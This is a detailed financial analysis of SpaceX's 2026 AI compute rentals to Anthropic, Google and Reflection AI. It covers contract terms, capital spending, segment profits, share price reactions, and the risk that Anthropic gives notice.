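The table leaves out Google's reduced fee for the summer of 2026. If that was about $2 billion, as SpaceX's figure for contracted sales suggests, even the last row becomes a small gain, though SpaceX would still lose about $0.6 billion at the high cost estimate. SpaceX would also keep 110,000 fairly new GPUs, which it could use for Grok.

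This is an unusually good position for an owner whose customer can leave after six months of full fees. Anthropic's minimum payments covered much less of the cost. If it had left in early November, it would have paid about $6.6 billion to use equipment that cost perhaps $15 billion.

SpaceX continued to sign short contracts. Bavto reports that in the first weeks of the third quarter it signed another $6.7 billion of cloud business covering six months from October. Most payback estimates are longer than six months, so SpaceX would need a renewal or a second customer to recover the cost of capacity it built only for such contracts.

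### Spending and installed power in 2026

SpaceX was building far more capacity than Anthropic and Google had rented, so it could use up cash even if their contracts paid back quickly. The AI segment's capital expenditure was $12.7 billion in all of 2025. It was $23.6 billion in the first half of 2026 and another $16.4 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The nine-month total of $40 billion equals a year and a half of both customers' full fees.

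| 2026 | AI capital expenditure ($ billion) | Whole company ($ billion) | Installed compute at the end (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 7.7 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| Second quarter | 15.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Third quarter | 16.4 | 19.6 | 1.7 |
| Fourth quarter (company forecast) | – | 35–40 | 2.5–3 |

The first-quarter total for the whole company comes from Phillips (2026), in *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What’s Really Coming Next*.

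SpaceX's second-quarter AI spending was 47.5% above analysts' forecasts, according to Patra and Kapadia (2026), in *SpaceX postQ*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that analysts had expected the whole company to spend about $13 billion that quarter. Johnsen then told them to expect spending in each of the next two quarters to be similar to the second quarter's, Fortune (2026) reported. Third-quarter spending was close to that, but in October he roughly doubled the forecast for the fourth quarter. SpaceX was therefore on course to spend $83 billion to $88 billion in 2026. Analysts had expected about $70 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

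Installed compute rose from 0.6 gigawatts in September 2025 to 1.7 gigawatts a year later. The 1.0 gigawatts reported for March exceeds the size of the known clusters. SpaceX's confidential March draft gave 0.7 gigawatts, which matches Colossus 1 and the first two clusters of Colossus 2. The May draft gave 1.0, so the extra 0.3 gigawatts is probably chips for the next expansion.

The $40 billion covers more than the capacity that earns the $26 billion of yearly rent. The chips Anthropic and Google rent need about 730 megawatts, or 43% of what SpaceX had installed by September. At $29 billion per gigawatt, that capacity cost about $21 billion, which both customers' full fees would cover in ten months. Of the $58.8 billion the AI segment had spent since 2023, the other $38 billion or so went into computers for Grok and smaller customers, and into unfinished sites. Rent from Anthropic and Google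 would not pay for all of that quickly, and SpaceX's own models would have to earn back much of it.

### Where the money came from

The Information calculated that SpaceX burned $16 billion in cash in the second quarter, about twice its revenue. SpaceX had started the quarter with $15.85 billion, so without new money it would have run out of cash by the end of June.

Investors supplied the difference through two sales in June: a share offering that raised $85.7 billion and $25 billion of notes, SpaceX's first public bonds. Some of this $110.7 billion may not have been available for data centers, because SpaceX had taken out a bridge loan in March and companies usually repay such loans when they raise longer-term money.

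By August all five sets of notes were trading below face value. Tunguz puts the 2031 notes at 98 cents on the dollar and the 2056 notes at about 90. He takes this as a sign that lenders doubted SpaceX's AI spending, and doubted it more the further ahead they looked. The larger discount on the longer notes is weak evidence of growing doubt, because the price of a 30-year bond falls much further than that of a five-year bond for the same rise in interest rates. If SpaceX sold the notes at close to face value, a rise of half to three-quarters of a percentage point would explain all five discounts. Lenders wanted somewhat more interest than in June, but they weren't pricing in a default.

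Capital expenditure figures also understate the obligations SpaceX was taking on. They exclude $3.9 billion of equipment that Cape Fear Advisors found SpaceX had financed in other ways in the first half of the year, including through leases with the investment firm Valor. In the third quarter, the company's unpaid bills grew by $5 billion.

The June money could cover the rest of 2026, but not the expansion Musk described on the October earnings call, when he said he would be surprised if SpaceX had less than 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027. In August the company had spoken of power and cooling for 15 to 20 gigawatts. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that reaching 13 gigawatts would cost at least $225 billion in 2027 alone, nearly nine times the yearly rent from Anthropic and Google. SpaceX would also have to buy chips worth 29% to 58% of Nvidia's current annualized revenue, while Nvidia's largest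 direct customer now accounts for 16%.

The target is therefore doubtful because of supply as well as money. Analysts expected SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, according to Gerut. Craig Moffett, an analyst quoted by EconoTimes, argued that a buildout on this scale needs customers outside the technology industry. Rents at 2026 prices would justify building 13 gigawatts, but that much new supply would tend to lower rents.

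### Reliability and Google's deadline

Bloomberg noted that SpaceX risked losing the Google contract if it missed the September 30 delivery date. The schedule was tight but realistic. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out in June that if SpaceX took 91 days, as it had for its first cluster at Colossus 2, it would finish in September, close to the deadline. The second cluster had taken only 64 days.

Building quickly may have made the sites less reliable. SpaceX reportedly ran them without backup power and cooling, and changed the managers in charge before the deadline. Most commercial data centers have spare generators and cooling units that take over when the main ones fail. Without them, a fault can stop thousands of chips at once. A company training a model can restart from its last saved copy and lose some hours of work, but a company serving customers is offline until the power returns. Outages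 are therefore a bigger problem for Anthropic and Google, which rented the chips to serve customers, than they were for xAI. SpaceX's large batteries can cover only short interruptions. SpaceX never published the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tenants pay less when the machines are down.

A lack of backup equipment might also help explain the $2.7 million per megawatt, since spare generators and cooling are a large part of the cost of building an ordinary data center. If SpaceX had to spend the industry benchmark of $12.3 million per megawatt instead, Google's share of the site would cost another $2.1 billion. That would lengthen the payback by a little over two months, but it would still be under a year on most of the estimates.

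The local disputes over gas turbines matter for a similar reason. SpaceX first powered both sites almost entirely with its own generators, so if it were ordered to switch off turbines before the grid could replace them, it would have to shut down chips too. The disputes had not visibly slowed the expansion by the end of September, when installed compute was 70% higher than in March.

SpaceX most likely delivered Google's chips, although the evidence is indirect. It installed about 0.7 gigawatts of compute between the end of March and the end of September, more than three times what Google needed. SpaceX therefore had enough hardware, but installed chips are not always ready for a customer. On October 20 Gerut listed Google among the companies leasing SpaceX's capacity. Johnsen and Musk said on that day's call that SpaceX was bringing about 200,000 GB300s online each month. At that pace, Google's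 whole order would take less than three weeks.

The grace period for late delivery ended on October 31. Musk said in late November that Google wanted more of SpaceX's compute, which suggests that Google had already received its first order.

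## What the accounts showed in August and October 2026

SpaceX has reported results twice since it listed its shares. On August 4 it published figures for the second quarter, when Anthropic paid a reduced fee for two months and Google's rental was only beginning. On October 20 it published figures for the third quarter, Anthropic's first full quarter as a tenant. By then SpaceX had renamed its AI segment "Super Intelligence" and added Cursor to it, a business it had bought for $60 billion in shares.

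| Segment | 2025 ($ billion) | Share | Second quarter 2026 ($ billion) | Share | Third quarter 2026 ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 4.09 | 22% | 0.96 | 12% | 1.77 | 12% |
| Connectivity (Starlink) | 11.39 | 61% | 4.29 | 55% | 5.25 | 36% |
| AI | 3.20 | 17% | 2.56 | 33% | 7.56 | 52% |
| Total | 18.67 | 100% | 7.81 | 100% | 14.58 | 100% |

The 2025 column covers a full year, so only the shares can be compared across the table. The second-quarter figures come from The Primer Desk, which took them from SpaceX's quarterly report, and the third-quarter figures come from Gerut.

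The AI segment supplied 17% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and its share tripled over the next six months. Boucher (2026) noted in *SpaceX Q3 2026* that the segment had brought in more revenue than Starlink for the first time that year. Connectivity revenue still grew 22% between the second and third quarters, and its share fell only because AI revenue nearly tripled.

Rockets and Starlink together made up 67% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and 48% in the third, when AI revenue first exceeded space revenue. The Verge had written prematurely in August that SpaceX "made more revenue as an AI company than a space company", and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* quoted the line. The Verge's comparison counted only the Space segment as space revenue and left out Starlink, which depends on about 10,000 satellites that SpaceX builds and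 launches itself.

SpaceX's AI business had second-quarter revenue 27% above analysts' average forecast, according to Patra and Kapadia. Analysts then raised their forecasts, but third-quarter revenue was still 17% above the $6.47 billion they expected.

### Customer B

SpaceX has to tell investors when one customer accounts for 10% or more of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name that customer. Both quarterly reports list a large buyer of computing power as "Customer B".

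Customer B accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's second-quarter revenue, or about $1.52 billion. If Customer B is Anthropic, its reduced fee for May and June was about 61% of the full rate. Google and any other customers would then have supplied about $0.1 billion of the quarter's $1.6 billion in new rental revenue.

In the third quarter, Customer B's share of revenue rose to 34.5%. Total revenue was $14.58 billion, so Customer B accounted for $5.03 billion, or about $1.68 billion a month. This is about a third more than Anthropic's original monthly fee, because Anthropic had rented more capacity by then.

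*Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic on October 29, citing a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond.

One anonymous source is weak evidence that Customer B is Anthropic, but it is hard to see who else it could be. Anthropic was the only large tenant for most of the second quarter. Even at its full rate, Google would have owed only $2.76 billion for the third quarter, little more than half of what Customer B paid. The Next Web had already pointed to Anthropic in August, based on the 19.5% figure.

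Anthropic thereby overtook the US government, long SpaceX's largest customer. The government is probably the "Customer A" that accounted for 20.9% of revenue in 2025, or an average of just under $1 billion a quarter. If so, Anthropic paid SpaceX about five times that in its first full quarter as a tenant.

### How much of the AI revenue was rent

SpaceX's AI segment reports revenue in two lines. In the third quarter, advertising brought in $538 million and "solutions and infrastructure" brought in $7.02 billion, according to EconoTimes. The second line covered subscriptions and data licenses in 2025, and now also includes rent and Cursor's revenue. SpaceX gave a separate figure for the new rental contracts for the second quarter, but coverage of the October results doesn't include one for the third, so the third-quarter rent is an estimate.

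Customer B provides the starting point. Subtracting its $5.03 billion from the larger line leaves $1.99 billion for everyone and everything else.

Part of that is subscriptions and data licenses. In the second quarter, the AI segment's revenue apart from the new rental contracts was about $0.96 billion. Advertising was probably around $0.4 billion of this, judging by its 2025 level and its decline early in 2026, which leaves about $0.55 billion for subscriptions and licenses. If these did not grow at all over the summer, the third quarter looks like this:

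| Source of AI revenue, third quarter | $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.03 | 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue |
| Google, other tenants and Cursor | about 1.4 | Remainder |
| Subscriptions and data licenses | about 0.55 | Estimate for the second quarter |
| Advertising | 0.54 | Reported |
| Total | 7.56 | Reported |

Rent was therefore between $5.0 billion and about $6.5 billion, or 34% to 44% of SpaceX's total revenue, and was probably somewhere in the middle. SpaceX listed new cloud agreements first among the main reasons for the segment's growth, followed by Cursor and the wider use of Grok, so neither Cursor nor Grok can have made a negligible contribution.

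Cursor contributed revenue for only part of the quarter. SpaceX had not yet completed the purchase on August 4 and, unlike with xAI, counts Cursor's revenue only from the day the deal closed. A full quarter of Cursor will raise the AI segment's reported revenue again, even without any new rent.

These figures also lower the estimate of what Google paid over the summer. Google must have paid less than about $1.4 billion, roughly half its full rate, and perhaps a good deal less. The $14.1 billion in contracted sales had seemed to allow for a reduced fee of about $2 billion, but that would account for everything Anthropic didn't pay, leaving no room for revenue from Cursor, Grok subscriptions or any other tenant. On the August earnings call, Johnsen said that the Google and Anthropic deals would "start to ramp either later this quarter or in October" (SpaceX, 2026). The rest of the contracted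 sales presumably came from smaller customers or from further capacity for Anthropic.

One other tenant, the AI developer Reflection AI, had been named by October. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), a Reuters report, listed it alongside Anthropic and Google. The report said SpaceX made its AI money mainly from renting out data centers, which makes the business more like a cloud provider's than an AI lab's.

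That description fits the third quarter, when rent made up at least two-thirds of the segment's revenue, but it fits the second quarter less well. In the second quarter, the new contracts supplied $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion in revenue, or 62%, and nearly all of its growth since the first quarter. The Next Web nevertheless wrote in August that the AI money had come "almost entirely" from renting out GPUs.

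Musk does not seem to expect this to reverse. When an analyst asked in August how much of the coming capacity SpaceX would reserve for Grok, he guessed that training Grok would take about 10%. The rest would go to inference and tenants, but he didn't say in what proportion. Inference for Grok could still take much of it if the model became popular.

### Which business made the profit

SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, after a loss of $143 million in the second. AI was the largest segment by revenue, but most of the profit came from Starlink.

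| Operating profit or loss ($ billion) | 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | −0.66 | −0.54 | about −0.01 |
| Connectivity (Starlink) | +4.42 | +1.66 | +2.37 |
| AI | −6.36 | −1.26 | +0.43 |
| Total | −2.59 | −0.14 | +2.79 |

(The third-quarter figure for Space is what remains after subtracting the other two segments from the total.)

The Connectivity segment earned 85% of the operating profit on 36% of the revenue. Its operating profit was 45% of its sales, compared with less than 6% for the AI segment.

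Starlink's margin looks better than it would at an independent satellite company. The Primer Desk points out that SpaceX launches its own satellites at cost, so the profit a launch company would charge ends up in Connectivity. Combining the rocket and satellite businesses removes this effect. Together they earned about $2.36 billion on $7.0 billion of revenue, a margin of 34%, which is still far above AI's.

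The AI segment's result nonetheless improved by $2.9 billion in six months, from a loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter, because of Anthropic's payments. Without those payments, and with the same costs, the segment would have lost about $4.6 billion in the third quarter. SpaceX as a whole would have had an operating loss of more than $2 billion, even with Starlink.

The first rental revenue added more to profit, dollar for dollar, than later revenue did. Between the first and second quarters, AI revenue rose by $1.74 billion and the segment's operating loss shrank by $1.21 billion, or about 70 cents for each new dollar of revenue. The share was this high because SpaceX was renting out chips it already owned and was already depreciating. On the August call, Johnsen spoke of "high incremental EBITDA margins", EBITDA being profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. The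 segment's adjusted EBITDA was $1.15 billion in the second quarter, while its operating loss was $1.26 billion. The difference is mostly depreciation of the chips.

Between the second and third quarters, AI revenue rose by $5.0 billion, but the segment's costs rose by $3.3 billion, to $7.1 billion, so only about 34 cents of each new dollar became profit. Depreciation on the $15.8 billion that SpaceX invested in AI during the second quarter would explain about $0.8 billion of the cost increase if the equipment lasts five years. Cursor's costs, which SpaceX now bears, explain some of the rest. SpaceX attributed the rise in costs over the past year mainly to continuing to build compute infrastructure.

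Because of these higher costs, the segment earned about a third of the $1.3 billion that Anthropic's original fee would have produced if nothing else had changed since the first quarter.

Renting may be much more profitable than the AI segment's small profit suggests, because the segment also pays for training and running Grok. SpaceX does not publish separate results for rental, but the cost assumptions used for the Google contract allow a rough estimate. Applied to Anthropic's original terms, with about 510 megawatts and a fee of $15 billion a year, they leave about 70% of the fee as operating profit. At that rate, Anthropic's $5.0 billion would have yielded $3.5 billion in the third quarter, well above what Starlink earned, and the rest of the AI segment would have lost about $3.1 billion.

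Rental may have been SpaceX's most profitable business by the autumn, and Grok and the company's other AI work may have used up nearly all of that profit. Rent covered the AI segment's running costs, which would otherwise have used up Starlink's profit, as they did in 2025.

The Primer Desk argued in August that only Connectivity earns profits that can survive new competitors, because the AI contracts let either side leave on 90 days' notice. The third-quarter results weaken part of that case, since the AI segment no longer loses money. But they also make its dependence on one customer clearer, because a 9% cut in Anthropic's payments, with costs unchanged, would have wiped out the segment's profit. Starlink had 13.6 million consumer subscribers at the end of September, and no single one could have a comparable effect on profit.

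Neither business came close to paying for construction. SpaceX's capital expenditure in the third quarter exceeded its revenue by $5 billion, and the money from June covered the gap. SpaceX's cash and cash equivalents fell from $93.5 billion at the end of June to $51.3 billion at the end of September, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). That drop probably overstates what SpaceX spent, because a company can also move cash into marketable securities, which it reports separately.

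SpaceX's operating profit of $2.79 billion is a better guide to how its businesses did in the quarter than the net income of $4.4 billion that most headlines used. Net income is normally lower than operating profit because a company still has to pay interest and taxes. SpaceX's was $1.6 billion higher, so more than a third of it must have come from something other than selling launches, internet service and compute, such as investment gains or a tax benefit. The quarter was also SpaceX's first profitable one as a public company, but it had reported only two.

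### How the shares reacted

SpaceX's shares fell sharply after the August results and rose after those in October.

SpaceX's share price rose 9.4% on August 4 to close at $125.33, before the company reported its earnings, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). It fell more than 8% in after-hours trading and closed the next day at $108.27, down 13.6%. The drop cut the company's market value by about $225 billion, three times the full headline value of the Anthropic and Google contracts. Part of it reversed the previous day's rise, so the shares were down about 5% from their August 3 close.

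Revenue was 14.6% above forecasts, and the net loss of $541 million was less than half of what analysts had predicted. Commentators attributed the fall in the share price to SpaceX's investment in AI, which was far higher than analysts expected, and to the lockup, an agreement that stops earlier shareholders from selling for a time after an offering. Fortune explained that publishing the results would release some of the locked-up shares, and that about 900 million more would follow after the third-quarter results. SpaceX had sold fewer shares than that in the offering.

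The share price recovered within six trading days. On August 13 it was $141.29, about 30% above the August 5 close and higher than before the release.

In October, SpaceX's shares rose about 8% the day after it released its results, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $4.4 Billion Profit as Revenue Jumps 161%* (2026). Wheatley (2026), in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*, linked the rise to results well above forecasts.

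That cannot be the whole explanation, because SpaceX had beaten the revenue forecast by slightly more in August. Both supposed causes of August's price movement were also present in October. Johnsen roughly doubled the fourth-quarter spending forecast on the October call, and investors knew that more shares would soon be free to trade. The most obvious difference is that SpaceX now reported a profit, including in the segment responsible for most of the spending. In August investors had to rely on Johnsen's claim that new data centers pay for themselves quickly. By October AI revenue had tripled in a single quarter, which made a larger construction budget easier to accept. This is only an interpretation, since two price movements are too few to separate the causes.

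### The June projection on September 30

In June, the two contracts were projected to bring in a combined $26 billion a year. The third quarter ended one day before Google's full fee began, so its results can be used to check only part of that projection.

| | Implied by the June terms | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monthly payment | $1.25 billion | about $1.68 billion |
| Google's monthly payment | $0.92 billion | less than about $0.5 billion |
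| Both, annualized | $26 billion | $20 billion to $26 billion |
| AI segment's share of revenue | 65% | 52% |
| Anthropic's payments compared with Connectivity revenue | 32% more | 4% less |

Anthropic alone was paying at an annual rate of $20.1 billion, 77% of the total projected for both customers. That was also more than SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, the comparison that had made the June figure famous. Adding Google's full $11 billion from October 1 would bring the total to about $31 billion a year, a fifth more than projected, provided SpaceX had delivered Google's chips and Anthropic's bill did not fall.

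SpaceX recognized between $6.6 billion and $8.1 billion in revenue from its rental contracts, including those with smaller tenants, between May and the end of September. That is a quarter to a third of $26 billion, earned in less than five months, two of them at a reduced fee.

SpaceX's revenue mix had changed less than the June calculations suggested, mainly because the rest of the company had also grown. Rockets and Starlink brought in $7.0 billion in the third quarter, compared with an average of $3.9 billion a quarter in 2025. Anthropic's share of revenue was 34.5%, almost exactly the share implied by adding payments under the June terms to 2025 sales. The match was a coincidence, because Anthropic was paying more than planned and SpaceX had grown faster than expected.

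SpaceX needed $8.3 billion of revenue in December to reach its target of a $100 billion annual run rate, but it averaged $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter. Google's move to its full fee could add at most $0.9 billion of the missing $3.5 billion. Johnsen had told analysts in August that cloud services would make the largest contribution to reaching the target, so most of the remainder would have to come from contracts that SpaceX signed after June.

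## October to December 2026: new terms, new customers and the right to leave

By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was paying SpaceX about a third more than the fee in the June prospectus. Anthropic (2026) explained the increase on October 26 in the prospectus for its own Nasdaq share offering. The two companies had signed and amended several agreements since May, and Anthropic now expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the original $1.25 billion.

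### What Anthropic agreed to

According to a passage quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms "extending into 2029". The fee reaches about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The agreements have "initial non-cancelable periods ending in January 2027 and March 2027". Once an agreement's period ends, either company can cancel it on 90 days' written notice.

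| | SpaceX's prospectus, June | Anthropic's prospectus, October |
|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Full fee begins | July 2026 | December 2026 (expected) |
| Most that Anthropic could pay | about $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| First possible notice | August 2026 | January 2027 and March 2027 |
| Earliest exit | early November 2026 | April or May 2027, and late May or June 2027 |

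The exit dates are uncertain by about a month because Anthropic gave the months the periods end in but not the days. Cape Fear Advisors counts from the start of each month, which puts the exits in early April and at the end of May. If the periods run to the last day of the month, the exits move to the start of May and the end of June.

The ceiling rose in at least two steps. It was $84.5 billion in an earlier, confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, according to a Reuters report relayed by 龙 in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. Anthropic seems to have added another $36 billion between that draft and the October filing.

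The additional $1.85 billion a month would rent about 220,000 GB300s at the price Google pays per chip. That is only a rough guide to what Anthropic is getting, but SpaceX could plausibly deliver that many chips, since the number is slightly more than it would add in a month at the pace it reported in October.

The end date has probably moved as well. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that if the agreements still ended in May 2029, Anthropic would leave between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion of the $120.5 billion unspent. SpaceX's reported revenue from Customer B, which is almost certainly Anthropic, narrows that range to roughly $15 billion to $18 billion. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would need until October or November 2029 to spend the rest. Alternatively, the end date may be unchanged, and "up to" may allow for a shortfall that large.

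### How SpaceX describes the same agreements

SpaceX has not named Anthropic in any filing since its June prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The company wrote in its August quarterly report that customers could generally leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period of "a number of months". In the October report, it described its cloud contracts as "typically three years and terminable by either party upon 90 days' notice".

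Both descriptions are consistent with Anthropic's account, but SpaceX did not disclose in its filings that its largest rental contract had more than doubled, or when the customer could leave. It did tell investors that a single customer owed 27.7% of the money customers owed SpaceX at the end of September.

The longer minimum period also weakens one of the reasons SpaceX gave the SEC in June for keeping the contract private, that either side could easily leave. It is harder for SpaceX to argue that it does not depend on an agreement that runs for at least several months at a much higher fee.

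### From $26 billion to $48 billion a year

Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month and Google's $920 million a month add up to $4.02 billion, or about $48.2 billion a year. That is 85% more than the $26 billion projected in June and 2.6 times SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. Like the June figure, the annual total is a run rate. SpaceX could first earn the full monthly amount in December 2026, provided it delivered everything on time.

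SpaceX's other businesses have also grown, so the contracts account for a smaller share of its revenue than the comparison with 2025 suggests. Excluding rent, revenue was running at very roughly $35 billion a year in the third quarter. With the full fees added, Anthropic would account for about 44% of SpaceX's revenue and Google for 13%.

The new fee also brings SpaceX closer to the $8.3 billion of revenue it needs in December to meet its run-rate target. Anthropic's full fee would add $1.4 billion to the third quarter's monthly average, and Google's would add at most $0.9 billion. The remaining gap of about $1.1 billion would have to be filled by Starlink, launches, Cursor and other tenants.

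The customers are committed to paying much less than the $48.2 billion. The table compares a full year of fees with what they would owe in 2027 if each gave notice as early as possible. Anthropic did not say how it divides the $3.1 billion between the two agreements, so the calculation assumes that one is still the original $1.25 billion contract and the other covers the rest. The result is a range because either agreement could have the earlier date.

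| Rent in calendar year 2027 | If the customer stays ($ billion) | If it leaves at the first chance ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 37.2 | 11.8–16.1 |
| Google | 11.0 | 2.8 |
| Total | 48.2 | 14.6–18.9 |

At the start of December 2026, SpaceX had about $19 billion to $23 billion of firm rent still to come from the two customers, including December's rent. That was less than half of one year's fees and about a seventh of the contracts' combined headline value of $151 billion.

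Once all the minimum periods end, the firm amount will fall to about $12 billion, or 90 days of full fees. That is nearly twice the $6.5 billion under the June terms, but SpaceX would still have three months to find a new tenant.

### The other tenants

Reflection AI, a startup that develops AI models, agreed in June to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029. According to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026), the total is $6.3 billion, which works out to 42 months. Constantin also notes that Nvidia makes the chips Reflection rents and has invested in Reflection. That makes the contract weaker evidence of independent demand than Google's, because some of the rent may come from money Nvidia invested.

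Reflection pays $1.8 billion a year, bringing the annual total to about $50 billion. Its fee is about 4% of what the three named tenants pay together, and losing Reflection would cost SpaceX less than losing 5% of Anthropic's business.

The $6.7 billion of six-month cloud business that Johnsen reported in August is much larger, and the customer was probably Anthropic. The evidence is circumstantial, but several things point the same way:

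- The fee averages $1.12 billion a month, which is more than Google pays and about seven times what Reflection pays.
- Six months from October end in March 2027, the same month as one of Anthropic's non-cancelable periods.
- Over three years, which SpaceX calls the typical length, that monthly fee adds up to $40 billion. Anthropic's original contract was worth about $45 billion, and the two together come to $85 billion, almost exactly the $84.5 billion in the confidential draft of its prospectus.

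Google is the only other known tenant of that size, but it signed in June, and its six firm months from October come to $5.5 billion. The match with Anthropic is imperfect, because SpaceX's earlier figure of $14.1 billion in contracted sales appears to include the notice period, while the $6.7 billion matches Anthropic's dates only if SpaceX left that period out.

If Anthropic was the customer, the $6.7 billion is already part of the $3.1 billion a month, and adding it to the $48 billion would count it twice. SpaceX's largest known contract since June would also have made the company more dependent on its largest tenant. Under the June terms, Anthropic accounted for 58% of the combined fees from Anthropic and Google. It now accounts for 74% of the fees from the three named tenants, Anthropic, Google and Reflection.

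### Musk's statements in November

On November 28, Musk said Google was interested in renting more computing capacity, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Musk says Google is interested in renting more computing capacity from SpaceX* (2026). The Milwaukee Sun's *Google eyes more SpaceX computing capacity, Musk says* reported on December 1 that he gave no further details, and it described an expansion of the existing deal only as a possibility.

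This is the seller's account of Google's interest, about a month before Google gains the right to leave. It is still believable, because Google rented its first chips as "bridge capacity" and may well want more. But Google could want more chips in November and still give them all back in 2027. Investors would learn something about Google's plans from an additional contract only if it came with a longer minimum period.

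Musk also warned SpaceX's engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offense and that renting out compute might be more profitable than using it to develop new AI capabilities, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*. Udinmwen adds that Musk was sidelining internal projects such as Grok Imagine, which generates images and video.

The remark seems meant more to make engineers count the cost of their experiments than to announce that SpaceX would stop building models. At Google's price, 10,000 GPUs rent for about $84 million a month. Before the rental contracts, an engineer who left that many chips idle for a month wasted some electricity and a month of the chips' useful life. By November, this could also cost SpaceX a month of rent if a tenant was waiting.

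On profitability, Musk was right at 2026 prices. A block of 100,000 GB300s would bring in about $2.5 billion a quarter from a tenant like Google. All of SpaceX's subscriptions and data licenses, including those for X, brought in roughly $0.55 billion in the second quarter, even though far more than 100,000 chips were available for Grok. This comparison is too harsh on Grok, because much of the spending on training a model pays off only later, if at all. But SpaceX would receive the rent every month and can only guess at Grok's future revenue.

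Rent was at most 44% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, so Udinmwen's article was premature in saying that the company already made more than half its money by renting to Anthropic and Google. At the full December fees, the two customers would supply about 57% of revenue.

### If Anthropic gave notice

Anthropic has a strong financial reason to leave eventually. In its November 2 prospectus amendment, it disclosed that it had used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). Anthropic did not name the supplier, but the amount is nearly identical to the $5.03 billion that SpaceX received from Customer B.

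That $5.0 billion was half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the quarter. Total compute costs rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents. Anthropic named the short-term compute as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss. It plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open.

Anthropic's bill from SpaceX is also about to grow. At $3.1 billion a month, it would come to $9.3 billion a quarter, or 55% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. Whether Anthropic can afford this depends on how fast its revenue grows. Cape Fear Advisors projects about $194 billion in revenue over the following four quarters if the third quarter's growth rate continues, and $82 billion if growth slows. A year of SpaceX's full fees would be 19% of the higher figure and 46% of the lower one.

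If Anthropic's growth slowed, its SpaceX contract would be the easiest large cost to cut. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity. Leaving their chips idle would therefore save it nothing. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A fall in demand for Claude would thus affect SpaceX quickly.

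Anthropic's reason to stay is that it would have nowhere else to go in early 2027. Most of the capacity it has arranged is not ready. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that as of June 30 Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Of all its commitments, about $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as the supplier finding financing or getting permits. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that before October 2027, so very little of the capacity can arrive by then.

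More reliable long-term suppliers will deliver sooner. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic will pay them about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027, compared with SpaceX's full fee of $37.2 billion a year. SpaceX charges more for the same capacity, but unless demand had fallen, Anthropic still could not give up that much capacity in the spring without limiting its customers again, as it did before May 2026.

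Some of the replacements may also be late. Anthropic warned investors that certain suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver capacity late, or never, without it. On October 25 Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies with no substantial revenue apart from AI data centers. He had an interest in saying so, because he was describing SpaceX's competitors. But if he was even partly right, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is the one most likely to last, even though it is expensive and Anthropic can cancel it, because SpaceX has already built the data centers.

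If Anthropic left completely, SpaceX would lose $9.3 billion in revenue a quarter, more than three times the whole company's operating profit in the third quarter, while most of its costs would remain. On the rough estimate above, Anthropic will be using about 545,000 GPUs by December, and SpaceX would need five more customers of Google's size to replace it.

SpaceX could accept a lower price and still make money. At $29 billion per gigawatt, the equipment behind Anthropic's contract cost roughly $28 billion, and depreciation over five years is about $5.5 billion a year. New tenants paying half of Anthropic's rate would bring in $18.6 billion, but they would be hard to find if compute were no longer scarce.

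The timing would hurt SpaceX as much as the lost rent. It already had $22 billion of firm commitments for 2027, and the Milwaukee Sun reports plans for more than $74 billion of new data centers in Texas and Arizona, equal to about a year and a half of both customers' full fees. According to Stanciuc, Musk argues that Starlink and launches make SpaceX safer than other companies that rent out GPUs. They do make it less likely to default. By the third quarter, Starlink was earning about $9.5 billion a year in operating profit, which is enough to pay the interest on a great deal of debt but far too little to fund construction at this pace.

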